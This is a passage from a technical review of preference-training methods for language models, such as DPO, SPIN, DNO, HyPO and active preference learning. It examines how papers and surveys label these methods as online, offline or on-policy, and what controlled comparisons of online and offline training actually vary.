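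Yuan and colleagues contrast their judge with the frozen reward model of standard RLHF because the judge keeps improving as the policy does. But $M_1$ scored the whole first set before DPO started, so the judge was also frozen within a round and changed only once, between the two rounds. Recording the label source as "the policy" would wrongly suggest that each update affects the next label.

The last field of the record is blank because the paper's training details give $\beta$ as 0.1 but don't specify the reference model. It could be $M_1$ in both rounds, or $M_1$ in the first and $M_2$ in the second.

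A later theoretical paper, *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026), does specify its reference model, which it resets to the current policy in every round. But its labels come from a different source. The reward for a response is its log-probability under the current policy, so no model scores the response against written criteria. The training objective pushes the new policy's log-ratios to match differences in this reward. If they match exactly, without any scaling constant, the odds between two responses square in each round. A policy that wrote A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time would write A 69% of the time after one round and 84% after two. These labels only strengthen the policy's existing preferences, whereas a prompted judge can prefer the response that the policy is less likely to write.

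### Direct Nash Optimization: a teacher among the policy's own samples

Direct Nash Optimization (DNO) looks for a policy that no other policy beats on average, even if the preferences are circular, with A preferred to B, B to C and C to A. Rosset, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Nash Optimization*, put it into practice as a form of iterative DPO. They divided about 60,000 prompts into three parts and used one part per round:

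1. The current policy, with 7 billion parameters, writes five responses to each prompt. An answer from GPT-4-Turbo, the teacher, joins them.
2. GPT-4-Turbo also acts as the judge and scores all six on a six-point scale.
3. Two responses form a pair if the better one scores at least 5 and leads by at least two points. A lead of one point is enough if the policy wrote the better one.
4. The policy trains for at most one pass on the new pairs and a limited share of older ones. The model from the start of the round is the reference.

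Rosset and colleagues call their algorithm "batched on-policy", which they place between offline and purely on-policy training. In a footnote, they admit to an "abuse of terminology". They explain that the algorithm isn't entirely online because it collects data in large batches, and isn't strictly on-policy because the teacher contributes. They avoid "offline" and "off-policy" because most of the training data is sampled from the current policy.

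Their own counts of new pairs allow a check on that reason:

| Round | Policy wrote both responses | Teacher's response preferred to the policy's | Policy's response preferred to the teacher's | Share with both from the policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25,900 | 30,700 | 4,200 | 43% |
| 2 | 62,900 | 20,300 | 19,400 | 61% |
| 3 | 10,900 | 7,100 | 32,400 | 22% |

The policy wrote between 61% and 81% of the responses in each round. But in the first and third rounds, most pairs contained one response from the teacher. Such a pair is off-policy under the strict definition even at the first update. If the first round used every new pair once in batches of 64, it lasted about 950 updates, and the other pairs were on-policy for only the first.

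The second-to-last column is also relevant to SPIN, whose rule would have counted the teacher as the winner every time. When Rosset and colleagues re-implemented SPIN with the same starting model and prompts, it won 16% of comparisons with GPT-4-Turbo on the AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmark, compared with 25% for DNO. A third version, which used GPT-4-Turbo's judgements but kept only pairs that the teacher won, reached 19%. In its last round, it kept 9,900 pairs, whereas SPIN's rule would have created about 100,000. SPIN's rule wasn't necessarily wrong about all the missing pairs, because the teacher may have won many of them by too small a margin to be kept.

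### Active preference learning: authors that training discards

Muldrew, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models*, assume that labels are expensive and that generating text is comparatively cheap. In one of their two tasks, a model with 774 million parameters learned to complete film reviews positively. Each round had four steps:

1. The latest model wrote two completions for each of 4,000 prompts.
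2. The team ranked the pairs by $\beta\,|h_\theta(x,y_1) - h_\theta(x,y_2)|$, the size of the difference between the log-ratios in the DPO loss, and took the top 128.
3. GPT-4 chose the better completion in each of the 128 pairs.
4. The team reset the model to its starting parameters and trained it with DPO for 50 epochs on all pairs collected so far. The reference model was the starting checkpoint.

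A large difference means that the policy ranks one completion far above the other. If GPT-4's label reverses that order, the pair produces a large gradient. In the first round the policy equals the reference model, so every difference is zero and ranking the pairs by difference gives no information. Muldrew and colleagues indeed found no clear advantage over random selection with 128 labels. With 256 labels, the average win rate against the starting model was 82%, compared with 76% for random selection.

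The reset leaves the policy lag undefined for most of the data. By the third round, the training set contains 128 pairs from the starting checkpoint, 128 from the first round's model and 128 from the second round's model. Because each round restarts from the original parameters, the first and second rounds' models are not earlier states of the current policy, and there is no count of updates from them to it. Their divergence from the current policy could still be computed, because token probabilities can be obtained from the saved models.

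Muldrew and colleagues call their method an online procedure because the labels don't exist in advance. They reserve "online learning" for a variant in an appendix that never resets the model and takes a single gradient step on each new batch. In this variant, the policy being updated is the one that generated the completions, but the 128 pairs aren't a random sample of its output because the method selects them from 4,000 by ranking.

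### HyPO: current responses that nobody labels

Hybrid Preference Optimization (HyPO) samples from the policy at every update but uses the samples only to measure how far the policy has moved. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, minimize the sum

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} + \lambda\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\Big[\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\Big]$$

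The first term is the ordinary DPO loss on a fixed set of labelled pairs. The second is the Kullback–Leibler penalty from the RLHF objective, with strength $\lambda$, estimated on responses freshly sampled from the current policy. Estimating the penalty requires no judge, because it uses only probabilities from the current policy and a fixed reference model, both already in memory.

The extra term compares the policy with the reference model on the policy's own samples, whereas DPO compares them only on responses in the dataset. Suppose there are three possible responses, and the reference model gives A and B almost 50% each and C 0.1%. The dataset contains only A and B. One policy gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.799, 0.200 and 0.001, and another gives them 0.72, 0.18 and 0.10. Both make A about four times as likely as B, so their DPO loss is practically the same. But the second policy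 produces C 100 times as often as the reference model does. About one in ten of its samples will be C, with a log-ratio of 4.6, which increases the penalty.

Song and colleagues prove that, when the reference model leaves some responses uncovered, a policy can fit the preference data well under DPO and still be infinitely far from the reference model. In their summarization experiments with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, HyPO had a lower divergence from the reference model than DPO (49 versus 69) and a higher win rate (50.5% versus 44.4%), averaged over three runs.

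The HyPO paper calls its new samples "online", although they are unlabeled, and calls the method hybrid. HyPO would be offline under a definition that requires new labels, and off-policy under the strict definition of on-policy, which looks at the preference pairs. Neither classification would reflect that the policy has to generate text at every update, which is the main additional computation compared with DPO.

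### The six records

| Method | Who wrote each response | Policy lag | Label source and updating | Refresh | Reference model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSO | The SFT model, with a ranking model filtering its output | 0 at first, then rising throughout | Ranking model, frozen | Never | SFT model |
| SPIN | Preferred: the dataset's author. Rejected: the policy at the start of this iteration or the last | Preferred: undefined. Rejected: starts at 0 or at one iteration's updates | Fixed rule: the dataset's response wins | Every iteration | Policy at the start of the iteration |
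| Self-Rewarding Language Models | The policy at the start of the round | Rises from 0 in each round | The same model as judge, updated between rounds | Every round | Not named |
| DNO | The policy at the start of the round, and GPT-4-Turbo | Policy: rises from 0, higher for reused pairs. GPT-4-Turbo: undefined | GPT-4-Turbo, fixed | Every round, keeping some older pairs | Policy at the start of the round |
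| Active preference learning | The starting checkpoint, then each round's final model | Undefined after the first 128 pairs | GPT-4, fixed | 128 new pairs per round, keeping all older ones | Starting checkpoint |
| HyPO | Pairs: the dataset's authors. Penalty samples: the current policy | Pairs: usually undefined. Samples: 0 | Pairs: people or a model, before training. Samples: none | Pairs: never. Samples: every update | SFT model |

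### Eight combinations

Yes-or-no answers lose much of this detail, but they can test whether current-policy responses, fresh labels and repeated rounds depend on one another. The criteria have to be generous for the test to work:

- Responses are current if the run keeps sampling from the policy as it changes and trains on the result, even if one set of samples then serves for a whole round.
- Labels are fresh if something evaluated the new responses during training. SPIN's rule doesn't qualify, because it would give the same verdict on any text.
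- A run has repeated rounds if it trains on one block of data for several updates and then moves to another. Requiring each round to generate and label responses would build fresh labels into the definition.

| Current-policy responses | Fresh labels | Repeated rounds | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Self-Rewarding Language Models, DNO |
| Yes | Yes | No | Online DPO, as Guo and colleagues run it |
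| Yes | No | Yes | SPIN |
| Yes | No | No | HyPO |
| No | Yes | Yes | Active preference learning with the reset |
| No | Yes | No | Only a stress test by Li and colleagues |
| No | No | Yes | sDPO |
| No | No | No | RSO, DPO on a public dataset |

Active preference learning is in the fifth row because, after each reset, the model being trained is not the one that wrote the newer responses. Someone who regards all the method's models as one policy would move it to the first row. The closest replacement in the fifth row would then be *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models* (2024), which chooses which pairs from existing datasets to label, but it trains a preference model and has no policy.

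None of these examples is a proper preference method that fits the sixth row. The run by Li and colleagues with a stale inference engine comes close, because a checker scored the starting checkpoint's answers during training, but it had no preference pairs. A team could send stored pairs to labellers one batch per update, but it's easier to label them all before training. Waiting makes sense if the policy's progress helps to decide which pairs to label, but then it's more convenient to buy labels in blocks, which divides the run into rounds.

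Under the strict definition of on-policy, some rows are empty for logical reasons. Both responses in a strictly on-policy pair are drawn independently from the same distribution, so a rule that ignores their content can only guess which is better. Such pairs therefore need fresh labels unless they repeat old responses word for word, which rules out the third and fourth rows for them. SPIN avoids the problem because its two responses come from different sources, and HyPO avoids it because its samples don't form pairs.

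The first row is also nearly empty, because a block of pairs stops being on-policy after the first update. Strictly on-policy training can have rounds only if each round replaces something other than the responses, such as the reward model in iterated online RLHF.

Under the looser criteria of the table, by contrast, logic rules out none of the eight combinations.

### Is one word enough?

These six methods may be unusual. Guo and colleagues and Gao and colleagues both wrote in 2024 that online but off-policy training is rare. If current responses and new labels nearly always occur together, one word could cover both, and authors could explain the exceptions. The six methods were listed because they fit the terms badly, so they can't show how common such cases are.

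More recent work weakens the claim that combining new labels with off-policy updates is rare. In 2025, Lanchantin and colleagues refreshed the generating model every 100 steps, so the run kept obtaining new labels while 99 of every 100 updates were off-policy. Hou and colleagues used the same pattern in ProtAlign in 2026, and asynchronous training systems routinely produce a smaller lag between the generating model and the model being trained. Nobody seems to have counted how many runs fall into each group, but researchers now choose this combination deliberately.

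One could keep "online" as the single term and define it as new labels on nearly current responses, arguing that a lag of a few steps hardly matters. That definition would cover most asynchronous runs, but readers would still have to guess what "nearly" means. It would also exclude HyPO, whose developers call its samples online.

The word "online" appears in descriptions of both HyPO and active preference learning, but the two methods need different resources, which matters to anyone planning a budget. HyPO requires text generation at every update but no new labels. In the film-review task, active preference learning generated 8,000 completions per round and collected 128 judgements. A team with spare computers but no labellers could run HyPO but not active preference learning.

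Training in rounds can change the result even when the responses and labels stay the same. Rosset and colleagues pooled the pairs from all three rounds of DNO, shuffled them and retrained the initial model on them for one pass. The win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 dropped from 25% to about 18%. On MT-Bench, a smaller test with 80 questions, the score rose from 7.48 to 7.70, so it isn't clear which run produced the better model. Both runs used the same judge and the same mixture of responses from the models' own family and GPT-4-Turbo, so only the refresh schedule in the record distinguishes them.

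## How surveys and papers classify the same methods

Many readers see how a survey classifies a method before they open the original paper. Four surveys from 2024 to 2026 cover much of the same work on preference training but divide it differently, so a method listed as online in one can be listed as offline in another.

### Four ways to divide the field

The simplest division is in *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks*, a 2024 survey by Winata, Zhao and colleagues. The survey has one chapter on online methods, one on offline methods, and one on methods that combine the two or work with either. It uses "on-policy" and "off-policy" to subdivide the online methods.

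Liu and colleagues base the classification in their DPO survey on the components of the DPO loss. Its four main branches are data strategy, learning framework, constraint mechanism and model property. The learning framework branch has three categories: "offline", "online" and "active" learning.

*Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) divides methods by whether the policy learns from its own responses or from externally supplied ones. Gao and colleagues break preference learning into a model, data, feedback and an algorithm, and don't sort algorithms by either pair of terms.

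| Survey | First division | What makes training online | Where iterative methods go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Model, data, feedback, algorithm | Feedback arrives in real time | No separate place |
| Winata and colleagues | Online, offline, combined or either | The policy collects examples by interacting with its environment | Under online DPO, but described as hybrid |
| Liu and colleagues | Four components of the DPO loss | Iteration, real-time feedback and on-policy learning | Mostly under online learning; self-play methods under learning objectives |
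| *Large Language Model Post-Training* | Off-policy, on-policy | Not used for sorting | In the on-policy chapter |

### The argument against sorting algorithms

Gao and colleagues object to the older habit of putting reinforcement learning with a reward model on one side and methods like DPO on the other. They think it has set up a barrier between two groups of researchers who work on the same problem. To show how much the two sides share, Gao and colleagues write the gradient of many training methods in a single form:

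$$\nabla_\theta = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \sim \mathcal{D}}\Big[\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \delta_t\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\Big]$$

Here $x$ is a prompt, $y$ is a response of $T$ tokens, and $\mathcal{D}$ is the source of the data. The coefficient $\delta_t$, which depends on the algorithm and the feedback, sets how strongly an update raises or lowers the probability of token $y_t$. Supervised fine-tuning uses the same positive coefficient for every token. A method that discards wrong answers gives their tokens a coefficient of zero.

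DPO's coefficient is positive for the preferred response and negative for the rejected one. In the earlier example, where $\beta$ was 0.1 and the term inside $\sigma$ was 0.3, the two values are about +0.04 and −0.04, ignoring a correction for length. The source of the data affects the formula only through $\mathcal{D}$. A researcher can therefore change $\mathcal{D}$ without changing the algorithm, which is why Gao and colleagues consider "online" a poor label for an algorithm.

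They still need the distinction elsewhere. Their chapter on data has one part on on-policy collection and another on off-policy collection.

Iterative methods are still hard to classify under this scheme. In Gao and colleagues' pseudocode, each training step either samples responses from the policy and gets feedback on them (online) or takes a labelled batch from storage (offline). In each round, an iterative method samples and labels a large block of responses, stores it, and then takes batches from storage for hundreds of steps. Read literally, the pseudocode makes such a run offline at almost every step, even though the stored data keep changing.

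### One sentence with three conditions

Liu and colleagues describe online DPO as an iterative method that keeps updating the policy on real-time feedback, "ensuring on-policy learning". Their definition combines repeated rounds, new labels and responses from the current policy, and they present the last as a result of the other two.

Training in rounds with new labels doesn't ensure on-policy learning, because after the first update of each round, the policy is no longer the one that generated the responses.

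Several methods that Liu and colleagues list under online learning also fail at least one of the conditions:

- RSO fails all three, because all its data are ready before policy training begins.
- OPTune uses a reward model to find the prompts with the worst responses and generates new responses only for those. It reuses the better responses, which earlier versions of the policy wrote.
- DPO-Mix-R and DPO-Mix-P combine samples from the policy with samples from a uniform distribution. The uniform samples are off-policy by design, and the mixture makes training converge faster.
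- HyPO gets no labels for its new samples.

One could read the sentence as describing the typical case. The same section also gives a looser definition of online learning, in which the model "updates based on newly generated data". This definition covers OPTune and HyPO. It could also cover RSO if "newly generated" means generated for this training run, but then it would cover DPO on any responses sampled from the starting checkpoint, which Lanchantin and colleagues use as their example of offline training.

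The third category, active learning, overlaps with the second. Liu and colleagues contrast online learning, which keeps generating new data, with active learning, which selects the most informative examples for labelling. Muldrew and colleagues did both, generating new completions in every round and selecting a few pairs for labelling. Liu and colleagues class this method as active, while Muldrew and colleagues call it an online procedure. Both terms are correct, since "active" describes how the team chose the pairs and "online" describes when the pairs were labelled.

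### Twelve methods in three taxonomies

The table below includes three methods not described earlier. RRHF trains the policy to rank several responses to a prompt in the same order as people or a reward model would. SPPO samples several responses from the policy in each round and estimates how often each would beat the policy's other responses. IPO-MD samples from a mixture of the current policy and the reference model, and a preference model labels the pairs. Guo and colleagues call their method OAIF (online AI feedback).

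Brackets mark classifications inferred from a survey's definitions rather than listed explicitly. The table has no column for Gao and colleagues because their answer in every row would depend on the run.

| Method | Liu and colleagues | Winata and colleagues | *Large Language Model Post-Training* |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on a fixed dataset | Offline learning | Offline DPO | Off-policy |
| sDPO | Offline learning, and two other branches | Offline DPO | (Off-policy) |
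| RRHF | Offline learning | Online, "SFT-like" | (Off-policy) |
| RSO | Online learning | Offline DPO | (Off-policy) |
| OAIF | Online learning | Online DPO | (Online preference optimization) |
| Self-Rewarding Language Models | Online learning | Online DPO | (Online preference optimization or iterative refinement) |
| SPPO | Self-play | Online, Nash learning | (Online preference optimization) |
| IPO-MD | Self-play | (Online, Nash learning) | Online preference optimization |
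| SPIN | Self-play | (Online) | (Mixed) |
| DNO | Self-play | (Online, Nash learning) | (Mixed) |
| HyPO | Online learning | (Combination) | (Mixed) |
| Active preference learning | Active learning | (Online DPO) | (Online preference optimization) |

The surveys agree on the clear cases, classifying DPO on a fixed dataset as offline and OAIF as online. But Liu and colleagues classify RSO as online and RRHF as offline, while Winata and colleagues do the reverse.

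Both methods collect their responses before training. Winata and colleagues say this about RRHF, whose responses can come from the model, other language models or people. Yet they open their online chapter by describing methods in which "data is continuously sampled". Judged by when the data is collected, each survey classifies one of the two methods correctly and the other incorrectly.

A team that can't generate text during training might mistakenly skip RSO because of its place in the DPO survey. RSO needs a lot of generation, but all of it happens before training.

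The self-play rows show a different kind of disagreement. Liu and colleagues list self-play under learning *objectives*, and "offline", "online" and "active" under learning *paradigms*. A method has one of each, so SPIN could be both self-play and online. But Liu and colleagues discuss SPIN, SPPO and DNO only as self-play, so it's unclear which paradigm they would assign to these methods.

They describe self-play as the policy generating its own preference data using "the model's own judgment capabilities", which reduces the need for human labels. This describes Self-Rewarding Language Models well, although they list that method under online learning, but it describes SPIN poorly because the model in SPIN doesn't judge anything.

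The 2026 survey cites four papers when it introduces online preference optimization. The DPO survey puts the methods from three of these papers under online learning and the fourth method, IPO-MD, under self-play, so someone who searched only its online section for related work would miss IPO-MD.

### Where the 2026 survey draws its line

*Large Language Model Post-Training* has the clearest first criterion of the four, because it depends only on where the responses came from. The survey also distinguishes its off-policy and on-policy regimes from offline and online reinforcement learning.

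Its definitions are close to the strict ones. On-policy learning uses responses sampled from the current policy, with feedback computed on those responses. Responses replayed from earlier policies count as off-policy. This rule would make nearly all iterative preference training off-policy if it were applied to every update.

The survey doesn't apply it that way. It covers online preference optimization in a section of its on-policy chapter but describes the method as having an "intermediate position". A summary table describes the method's data as preferences "refreshed from current-policy candidates or periodically updated comparison data". "Periodically updated" sets no limit on the interval, so it would include data refreshed every 1,000 updates.

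In a later section of the same chapter, "on-policy" or "strongly on-policy-like" describes methods that repeatedly generate responses, assess them and train on the result, even if a run stores some responses and reuses them later. A response reused after several updates came from an earlier policy, so it's off-policy under the first definition.

The survey partly resolves the conflict by assigning a method to a regime according to what *primarily* drives its updates, so a few old responses don't change the classification. This helps more with an asynchronous run, where the policy is two or three updates ahead of the version that generated the responses, than with a round of several hundred updates, where nearly all the training uses responses from an earlier version.

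Still, readers of this survey are more likely than readers of the others to look up the details of a method, because "intermediate" is clearly an incomplete description, while "online DPO" sounds complete.

### One method under many names

Descriptions of the training run in Self-Rewarding Language Models differ widely. Yuan and colleagues had their model write and score two large blocks of responses, and trained it with DPO on each block in turn.

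Guo et al. and Liu et al. classify the method as online, while Lanchantin et al. classify it as semi-online. *Online Self-Preferring Language Models* calls its data offline.

Winata and colleagues classify iterative DPO in two ways. Their main table lists it under online DPO, but in the text they call it a hybrid because it samples data online and optimizes the loss offline. Their survey has a chapter on combined methods, but iterative DPO isn't in it. They also say that self-rewarding methods usually follow the same procedure as iterative DPO, and that some papers use the two names interchangeably.

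All of these descriptions fit the same record. If the team made one pass over each block, the two rounds lasted 248 and 434 updates. Only the first update in each round used responses from the current policy, while the other 680 used responses from an earlier version of it.

The run could be called "online" because new data arrived at two points, or "offline" because none arrived at the other 680 updates. "Semi-online" is more informative than either term, but it also covers a run that refreshes its responses every five updates.

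Liu and colleagues also simplify the method itself. They describe the model as generating both the prompts and the responses, but in the experiments by Yuan and colleagues, a separate model with fixed parameters wrote the new prompts. This difference affects how much of the process the policy controls, but not whether the method is online.

### A comparison table that is looser than its own appendix

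Most papers on a new method also assign such labels, in a table comparing it with earlier work. The table in Guo and colleagues has rows for offline DPO, two other offline losses (IPO and SLiC), RSO, Iterative DPO and OAIF. Its columns show whether each method works without a reward model, whether its generation is on-policy and whether its feedback is online. OAIF is the only method with all three properties.

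RSO and Iterative DPO get credit for on-policy generation and online feedback. The main text agrees, saying that these methods make the alignment of a policy "online and on-policy". The definitions in the paper's appendix lead to a different result:

| Method | Generation according to the table | Updates that meet the appendix definition of on-policy |
|---|---|---|
| DPO on a fixed dataset from another model | Off-policy | None |
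| RSO | On-policy | None, because of the filter |
| Iterative DPO | On-policy | The first in each round |
| OAIF | On-policy | All, apart from the effect of the sampling temperature |

In the main text, just before discussing RSO, Guo and colleagues say that DPO remains off-policy even after preliminary fine-tuning, because the policy gradually moves away from its starting point. This is an argument against the generous entries, and it also applies to RSO, because RSO never refreshes its responses.

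More charitably, "on-policy generation" in the table could mean only that the responses come from some version of the model in training. Iterative DPO fits that meaning, and so does RSO if one ignores the filter. Many other papers use "on-policy" in a similarly loose sense. But the paper with this table also uses the strict sense, and the table doesn't show which one applies.

The generous entries probably reflect the argument Guo and colleagues were making about reward models. They grant that RSO and Iterative DPO have solved the problem for the policy, then point out that the reward model still learned from another model's responses. That argument doesn't depend on whether the two methods are strictly on-policy, so they had little reason to check. There is no sign that the entries were meant to flatter OAIF. Under the strict definition, it would have been the only on-policy method in the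 table, so its advantage would have looked larger.

### How methods end up under the wrong heading

Part of the explanation is that, in a hierarchy, a method placed in a small group also takes on the label of every larger group that contains it. Liu and colleagues group RSO with RS-DPO and ROPO because all three use rejection sampling. The group appears in a passage on sampling strategies for online DPO, so RSO is classified as an online method. Winata and colleagues place RRHF among "SFT-like" methods, which have losses similar to supervised fine-tuning. The whole group is in the online chapter, and its other methods do sample from the policy repeatedly, unlike RRHF. In both cases the small group makes sense, but the label above it doesn't fit every member.

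ReST also belongs to the SFT-like group. It alternates between adding the policy's own samples to a dataset and training on that dataset. Winata and colleagues describe these steps as separate "offline stages" in a chapter on online methods. The 2026 survey cites ReST among its on-policy and on-policy-like loops.

A hierarchy can place a method in more than one branch. Liu and colleagues discuss sDPO and Curri-DPO in three branches, which cover how the methods order the data, their use of offline learning, and how they replace the reference model. A reader who finds all three passages gets a fairly complete picture. Liu and colleagues could have listed SPIN twice in the same way, under self-play and under a learning paradigm.

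The definitions also come from different fields. Winata and colleagues say they follow the reinforcement-learning literature, so their online agent interacts with an environment, and their offline data come from "human demonstrations". This definition of offline data suits a robot that learns by copying people, not DPO, which learns from comparisons between responses that models usually wrote. In their section on reward models, they instead call a reward model "offline" if it is trained separately from the policy and "online" if the two are trained jointly. By that standard, the reward model in ordinary RLHF is offline, although the survey's chapter on online methods begins with RLHF.

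Both definitions are reasonable, but they address different concerns. Liu and colleagues start from the mismatch between a fixed dataset and a changing policy, and present online DPO as the remedy. This may be another reason they place RSO where they do, since it was also an attempt to reduce the mismatch, in a different way. Gao and colleagues took their definition from the *Alignment Guidebook*, which is mainly concerned with access to human preferences.

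Some labels seem to come directly from the papers being surveyed. Liu and colleagues describe DNO as a "batched on-policy algorithm", repeating Rosset and colleagues' phrase but leaving out their footnote qualifying it.

All four works that the 2026 survey cites for online preference optimization have "online" in their titles. This doesn't show that the survey misclassified them, and the pattern may simply reflect searching for papers by title. But it would also fit a tendency for surveys to group methods by the names their developers gave them. If surveys do this, a method that samples from the current policy but has "self-play" or "active" in its name will probably appear in another section.

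### The case for broad headings

These complaints may ask too much of a survey heading. The DPO survey cites more than 200 works, and listing the authors, lags, labels and reference models for each would overwhelm the reader. A newcomer first needs to know that some methods train on a fixed dataset and others keep generating data. "Offline" and "online" convey that distinction well, and the surveys agree on the best-known examples.

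Two of the surveys also note limits to their categories. *Large Language Model Post-Training* describes its classifications as "dominant analytical assignments" rather than "immutable labels". Winata and colleagues write that iterative DPO becomes online DPO when the preference dataset in each iteration has size one. They add that the reference model may still differ, since some methods keep the SFT model and others use the policy from the previous iteration.

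It's also hard to design better categories. Liu and colleagues say that the taxonomies of Gao and colleagues and of Winata and colleagues are too simple and miss technical distinctions. They criticize Wang and colleagues' survey for using reinforcement learning, reward modelling, feedback and optimization as its dimensions, because reinforcement learning is itself a kind of optimization. They also think Xiao and colleagues' survey hides the connections between methods because it organizes DPO research by separate research questions. But Liu and colleagues' own online, active and self-play categories overlap in much the same way as the dimensions they criticize.

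These are good reasons for broad chapter headings, but they don't explain why the tables leave out finer information that they have room for. The main table in Winata and colleagues has ten columns of ticks and crosses for each method. Five record the type of data, such as text or images, three record the language, and two record whether rewards apply to whole responses or to single tokens. Most of the methods for language models have the same three ticks, for text, English and whole responses. No column records who wrote the responses or when they were labelled, though these details would distinguish RSO, RRHF and OAIF.

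## What comparisons of online and offline training vary

Several papers report that online training beats offline training, but most of their experiments change more than one thing at a time. The two runs in a comparison (its arms) can differ in the sources of their responses and labels, the number of labels, how often they refresh their data, the loss and the amount of compute. Any of these could explain a difference in the results.

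### A new labeller together with new responses

In 2024, Guo and colleagues compared online and offline DPO on a summarization task called TL;DR and on two dialogue tasks. In both arms, the policy started as a fine-tuned copy of PaLM 2-XS, the smallest of the three PaLM 2 models in the study. The offline arm trained on a fixed dataset of human comparisons. In the online arm, the policy wrote two new responses at every step, and the much larger PaLM 2-L chose between them. Human raters then compared the finished models and scored their responses from 1 to 5:

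| Task | Online preferred | Tie | Offline preferred | Quality, online | Quality, offline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR | 63.74% | 28.57% | 7.69% | 3.95 | 3.46 |
| Helpfulness | 58.60% | 21.20% | 20.20% | 4.08 | 3.44 |
| Harmlessness | 60.26% | 35.90% | 3.84% | 4.41 | 3.57 |

On TL;DR, the online arm also won with two related losses, 65% to 4% with IPO and 71% to 2% with SLiC, so the advantage isn't specific to the DPO loss. The online models wrote longer responses, which raters often prefer, but their summaries also scored higher than others of similar length.

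The arms differed in both the source of the responses and the labeller, so these scores can't separate the two effects. The number of labels also differed. The online arm collected 128 new labels per step and overtook offline DPO only after 4,000 steps, by which time PaLM 2-L had labelled about 512,000 pairs. The offline arm kept reusing its dataset and began to overfit at around step 3,500. This overfitting doesn't explain the gap in the human ratings, though, because the team picked the best model from each arm for that test.

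In another online run on TL;DR, PaLM 2-XS replaced PaLM 2-L as the judge. The table arranges the quality scores by who wrote the responses and who labelled them, with a dash for any combination the comparison doesn't include.

| Training responses | Labels from people | Labels from PaLM 2-L | Labels from PaLM 2-XS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed dataset | 3.46 | – | – |
| Current policy | – | 3.95 | 3.41 |

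The policy still wrote its own responses, but the smaller judge lowered the score by 0.54 points, slightly more than the 0.49-point gap between online and offline DPO. With a judge no larger than the policy, online training had no advantage over the fixed dataset.

PaLM 2-XS may well be a worse labeller than the people who compared the responses in the dataset, so the new responses could still have helped by making up for that. To find out, the team would have needed one more run, in which PaLM 2-L relabelled the fixed dataset.

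When Guo and colleagues replaced the PaLM 2-L judge in online DPO with a reward model, the resulting policy won less than 30% of comparisons against the version trained with the judge. The reward model came from their run of RLAIF, which is RLHF with preferences from a language model instead of people. PaLM 2-L had supplied those preferences, so both versions of online DPO ultimately relied on the same model.

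The reward-model run shows that feedback changes a great deal when it passes through a reward model. The paper's conclusion does not account for this. It attributes the gap between online DPO and RLAIF to the learning procedure alone, on the grounds that the feedback comes from the same model in both. Comparing RLAIF with the online DPO run that used the reward model is a fairer test of the learning procedure, because both use the same reward model and sample from the policy. Online DPO won that comparison as well.

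### The same preferences in both arms

Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, controlled more of these factors. They made sure that both arms learned from the same preferences:

1. A "golden" preference model with 11 billion parameters relabels an existing dataset. Its choices count as the truth for the rest of the experiment.
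2. The offline arm trains a policy with 770 million parameters directly on the relabelled pairs.
3. The online arm uses the same pairs to train a proxy preference model, also with 770 million parameters. The policy then writes new responses, and the proxy labels them.
4. The golden model compares each finished policy with a fixed baseline on 2,048 prompts.

Both arms use the IPO loss, which for one pair has the form

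$$\big(h_\theta(x,y_w) - h_\theta(x,y_l) - c\big)^2$$

where $h_\theta$ is the same log-ratio as in the DPO loss and $c$ is a positive constant. DPO always gains something from pushing the two log-ratios further apart, while IPO aims for a gap of exactly $c$.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, an online agent has an obvious advantage because it receives true rewards for its new actions. In this comparison, the proxy's only information about the golden model's preferences came from the pairs that the offline arm already had, so Tang and colleagues thought it unclear in advance whether new responses would help.

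The online arm reached a higher peak win rate than the offline arm on all four datasets, and it generally did better at the same Kullback–Leibler divergence from the supervised fine-tuning (SFT) model. Tuning doesn't explain the result, because the team tried three learning rates, three values of $\beta$ and up to 20,000 steps offline, but mostly kept to one setting and 4,000 steps online.

The online and offline arms still differed in labels and compute. With batches of 32, the online run used 128,000 proxy labels in addition to the original pairs. It also needed more compute to train the proxy and generate the responses. Tang and colleagues compared the methods at equal divergence from the SFT model, not at equal compute, so their curves don't show which method is better for a team with a fixed amount of compute.

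#### The same data in a different order

One of their controls isolates the effect of when the responses were generated. They saved every batch from an online run, including the proxy's labels, and trained a new copy of the SFT model on these batches. When the batches are in their original order, this offline run is identical to the online run except for rounding differences in the hardware. They then shuffled the batches and trained again.

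The shuffled run uses the same responses, labels and loss as the online run, but in a random order, so its first batch might contain responses that the online policy generated at step 3,000. On most of the datasets, the shuffled run did little better than ordinary offline training, but on one from Chat Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, it came close to the online run.

This experiment gives the clearest evidence here that responses help more when the current policy is likely to write them. An approximate match can be enough. When Tang and colleagues shuffled the batches slightly, performance held steady, and it dropped sharply only with heavier shuffling. Lanchantin and colleagues, who used the same label source in every arm, likewise saw little loss in mathematics performance when they refreshed the responses only every 100 steps.

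#### Five possible reasons

The shuffled run was one of several tests of why online training did better:

| Possible reason | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Online data cover more kinds of response | Train offline on the shuffled online data | Most of the gap remained |
| The fixed dataset contains poor responses | Train offline on responses from the finished online policy | Slightly better than the SFT model |
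| Offline policies can't tell good responses from bad | Compare each policy's accuracy at ranking pairs with its win rate | Offline policies ranked better but wrote worse |
| The loss contrasts two responses | Train only on the preferred response | The gap remained on two of three datasets |
| The policy is too small | Repeat with 3 and 11 billion parameters | The gap narrowed slowly |

The second result is surprising because the training data were excellent by the experiment's own standard. The finished online policy generated both responses in every pair, and the golden model labelled them. Yet a policy trained on these pairs ended up far worse than the online policy.

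Further tests suggest that the responses were too different from what the SFT model would write. Tang and colleagues built two datasets and labelled both with the golden model. One paired responses from the SFT model with responses from the online policy at step 800, and the other paired responses from steps 800 and 4,000. The policy learned more from the pairs that included an SFT response, even though the other pairs came from better models.

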